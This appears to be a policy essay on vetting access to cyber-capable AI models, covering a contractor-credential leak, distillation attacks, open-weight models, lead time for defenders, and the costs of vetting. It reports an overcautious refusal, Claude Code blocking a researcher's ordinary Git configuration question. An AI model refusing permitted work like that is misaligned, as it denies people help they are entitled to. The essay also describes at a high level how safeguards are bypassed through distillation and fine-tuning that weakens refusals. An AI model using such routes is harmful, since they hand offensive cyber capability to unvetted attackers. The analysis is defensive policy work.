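In April 2026, Anthropic used the strictest form of vetting for Claude Mythos Preview, announcing it for a small set of hand-picked organisations. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Bloomberg, members of a private online forum gained access the same day, using the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) adds that they guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. They were reportedly still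 using the model when Bloomberg published the story on 21 April, though not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

The leak came through a supplier, so stricter vetting of customers wouldn't have prevented it. Adding members also increases the number of people who could leak. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 organisations in June, up from roughly 50. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one would rise from 39% to 87%. OpenAI limited its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers at first, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

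### Shared detection among providers

A ban by one provider doesn't stop the same people from opening accounts with another. Providers could share signs of a fraudulent network, such as its payment details or how its accounts behave, so that others can block it before it starts. The roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February had all got past its own checks, but other developers might have recognised some of them.

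The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has coordinated some of this work, though uncertainty about antitrust law has limited it. Just Security expects narrow exchanges to be lawful under the "rule of reason", under which American courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But each exchange needs its own legal analysis, and cautious company lawyers will slow the work down.

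Cybersecurity firms once had the same worry about antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and the following year Congress passed a law protecting it. An article in Just Security proposes the same two steps for AI. IAPS recommends that officials first investigate the legal barriers, including data privacy, and propose changes only if they find a need.

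Sharing accusations also spreads mistakes. A company that one provider wrongly accuses of distillation could lose access to every leading model in a day. Providers can reduce this risk by sharing the evidence and letting each provider decide for itself. Even perfect sharing does not affect providers that don't take part, or people who run open-weight models at home.

### Computing power and expiry dates

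A control on computing power, such as the American chip rule, can delay a rival's next large model whatever form it takes, though some data centres lose customers or have to wait for licences. Such a control doesn't restrict people who download existing models, and a $168 attack doesn't require a computing cluster.

Every control weakens as similar models appear, so drafters can give each one an expiry date and allow renewal only if new tests support it. H.R. 8283 would have officials reassess distillation attacks annually for three years, and IAPS calls for at least annual reviews for five years.

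Even annual reviews are too slow for hacking ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that Moonshot's model, whose weights were released in November, matched a restricted Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. If a control had begun in June and been reviewed annually, its first review would have come seven months after the open equivalent was released. Retesting whenever a developer publishes a stronger open model makes more sense.

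Frequent testing takes skilled staff away from other work, and developers who want to sell more widely will push for controls to expire early. A distilled student model that its maker uses only internally could also make a control pointless without testers knowing.

### The weakest-seller problem

Unvetted people can always use the best model that anyone offers without checks. Suppose three companies sell models that are equally good at hacking. Two ask for a passport and proof of employment, while the third accepts any payment card. A criminal whom the first two refuse will buy from the third. The strict companies prevent almost no misuse, and they lose honest customers who dislike the checks.

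Strict checks still help if the more lenient company's model is less capable. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that the model helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing, but was far behind the leading American models. Someone OpenAI turned away could therefore still get help, but from a less capable model. Kimi K3.1 Pro removed this benefit of strict checks for models at Mythos 5's level, but not for the stronger ones released since June.

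Open-weight models are the hardest to restrict because people can get them without a seller. The Decoder also notes that they cost much less to run than closed models and that users can easily bypass their safeguards. A government could require every company that hosts them on its territory to vet users. Only people who can run a large model on their own hardware or find a host abroad would then avoid vetting.

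An agreement among the leading developers on minimum checks would also help, if antitrust law allowed it, but it wouldn't bind Moonshot. Without a common rule, a developer's strict checks mostly just delay circumvention.

### One rule in all five deployment forms

Suppose a government prohibits providing advanced cyber capability to any person whom an approved body hasn't vetted. A developer whose model has this capability approves a firm that companies hire to attack their systems and find weaknesses.

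A developer can't vet everyone who might download a model, so it isn't allowed to publish the weights. A breach would be obvious and the government could fine the developer, but no penalty would bring the copies back. A foreign developer can also publish a comparable model beyond the government's reach.

The rule works best when a firm uses the model through an API, because the developer knows the firm, keeps records of its requests and can close its account. The public version of the same model is harder to handle because it has the ability but usually refuses to use it. For that version, the rule should count what an unvetted person can get from the model with its safeguards on, and testers should try hard to defeat those safeguards before the developer releases it.

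Suppose a firm builds a wrapper product around the model, such as a scanner that looks for flaws in its customers' software. The firm must get its customers vetted if they can direct the model, but not if they receive only reviewed reports. The firm will usually see misuse before the developer does, so the rule should require it to report misuse and let the government penalise it if it doesn't.

If a firm fine-tunes a restricted model on its old reports, the new version should stay in the restricted tier. The greater danger is an unvetted customer who fine-tunes the public model and weakens its refusals. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't appear to offer public fine-tuning for their strongest models, so this route seems closed for now. If they reopen it, the access rules should require them to test every fine-tuned version before serving it.

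**Distilled student.** The firm's records contain answers that the public model would refuse to give, which makes them valuable training data. Limiting the number of users does little to limit the amount of data. If 75 people each sent 200 requests a day for 250 working days, they would produce 3.75 million exchanges, more than Anthropic says Moonshot collected. A student model trained on those records would fall under the rule, but only its maker might know that it existed. The developer's best chance of enforcing the rule is to notice the collection while it is happening.

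### How much time vetting buys

The rule can't keep an ability from attackers forever, but it can let defenders use it first. If a comparable open model appears after G months and defenders need P months to prepare, then

lead time = G − P

Estimates of G are fairly close together. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, gives a similar figure. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5.

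There seems to be no good published estimate of P, so the table shows results for three values. A negative result means that the open model arrives before defenders are ready.

| Time defenders need | Open model after 4 months | After 5 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | −2 months | −1 month | 1 month |
| 12 months | −8 months | −7 months | −5 months |

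A control with a negative lead time can still be worthwhile, even though it doesn't last until defenders are ready. If defenders need 12 months to prepare and everyone gets the model at once, attackers have it for all 12 months. Giving defenders a five-month head start reduces that exposure to seven months.

P also varies between defenders. A browser maker can fix a flaw within days and update its users' browsers automatically, while a hospital may have old equipment that nobody can update for years. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a flood of serious flaws in October and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. Lambert expects the rise in known flaws to take a long time to level off. Each stronger model may also find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders may never finish preparing.

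Slow approval shortens the head start. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. An organisation that joined the Mythos group in June had about two months less lead time than one that joined in April. Each month that better defences against distillation add to G would give everyone another month of lead time.

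### Objections and replies

Vetting requires people to give up privacy. Anthropic asks for identity documents and normally keeps members' data to look for misuse. A security firm's prompts may describe flaws that its clients haven't fixed, which would make the stored records very attractive to a thief. Anthropic already exempts some organisations from retention and plans to let eligible ones keep the data in cloud storage they control. An independent verifier could also confirm that a user is approved without revealing the user's name. This would protect honest users well but make it harder to connect one person's activity across several providers.

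Vetting also gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. OpenAI says it wants objective criteria and doesn't think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Shevlane suggests that governments or other bodies could make the decisions instead of developers. Anthropic's current terms let it alone decide whether to withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies. An outside body with published criteria and a right of appeal would be a clear improvement. Giving the decision to one government would create a different problem, since that government may want the best hacking tools for itself.

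Independent researchers find it harder to prove they are legitimate. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes being blocked after asking Claude Code about configuration options in Git, a common programming tool. Individuals can apply to Anthropic only for Defense Access, so a lone researcher who writes exploits for a living can't get the right tier. Anthropic says it expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI's higher tier is open to approved individuals, which suggests Anthropic could relax its rule and still vet applicants.

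People in excluded countries have the strongest complaint. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an organisation that include its legal environment and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over access. A hospital may fail on those grounds through no fault of its own. It then gets the capability only when an open model is released, at the same time as its attackers, so it has no head start.

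A fix to shared software protects everyone who installs it. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic promises $35 million in credits for organisations that work on open-source security. Such fixes don't help with software that only the hospital uses. A vetted firm elsewhere could examine that software and send back a finished report, if the developer's regional rules allowed the firm to take the hospital as a client.
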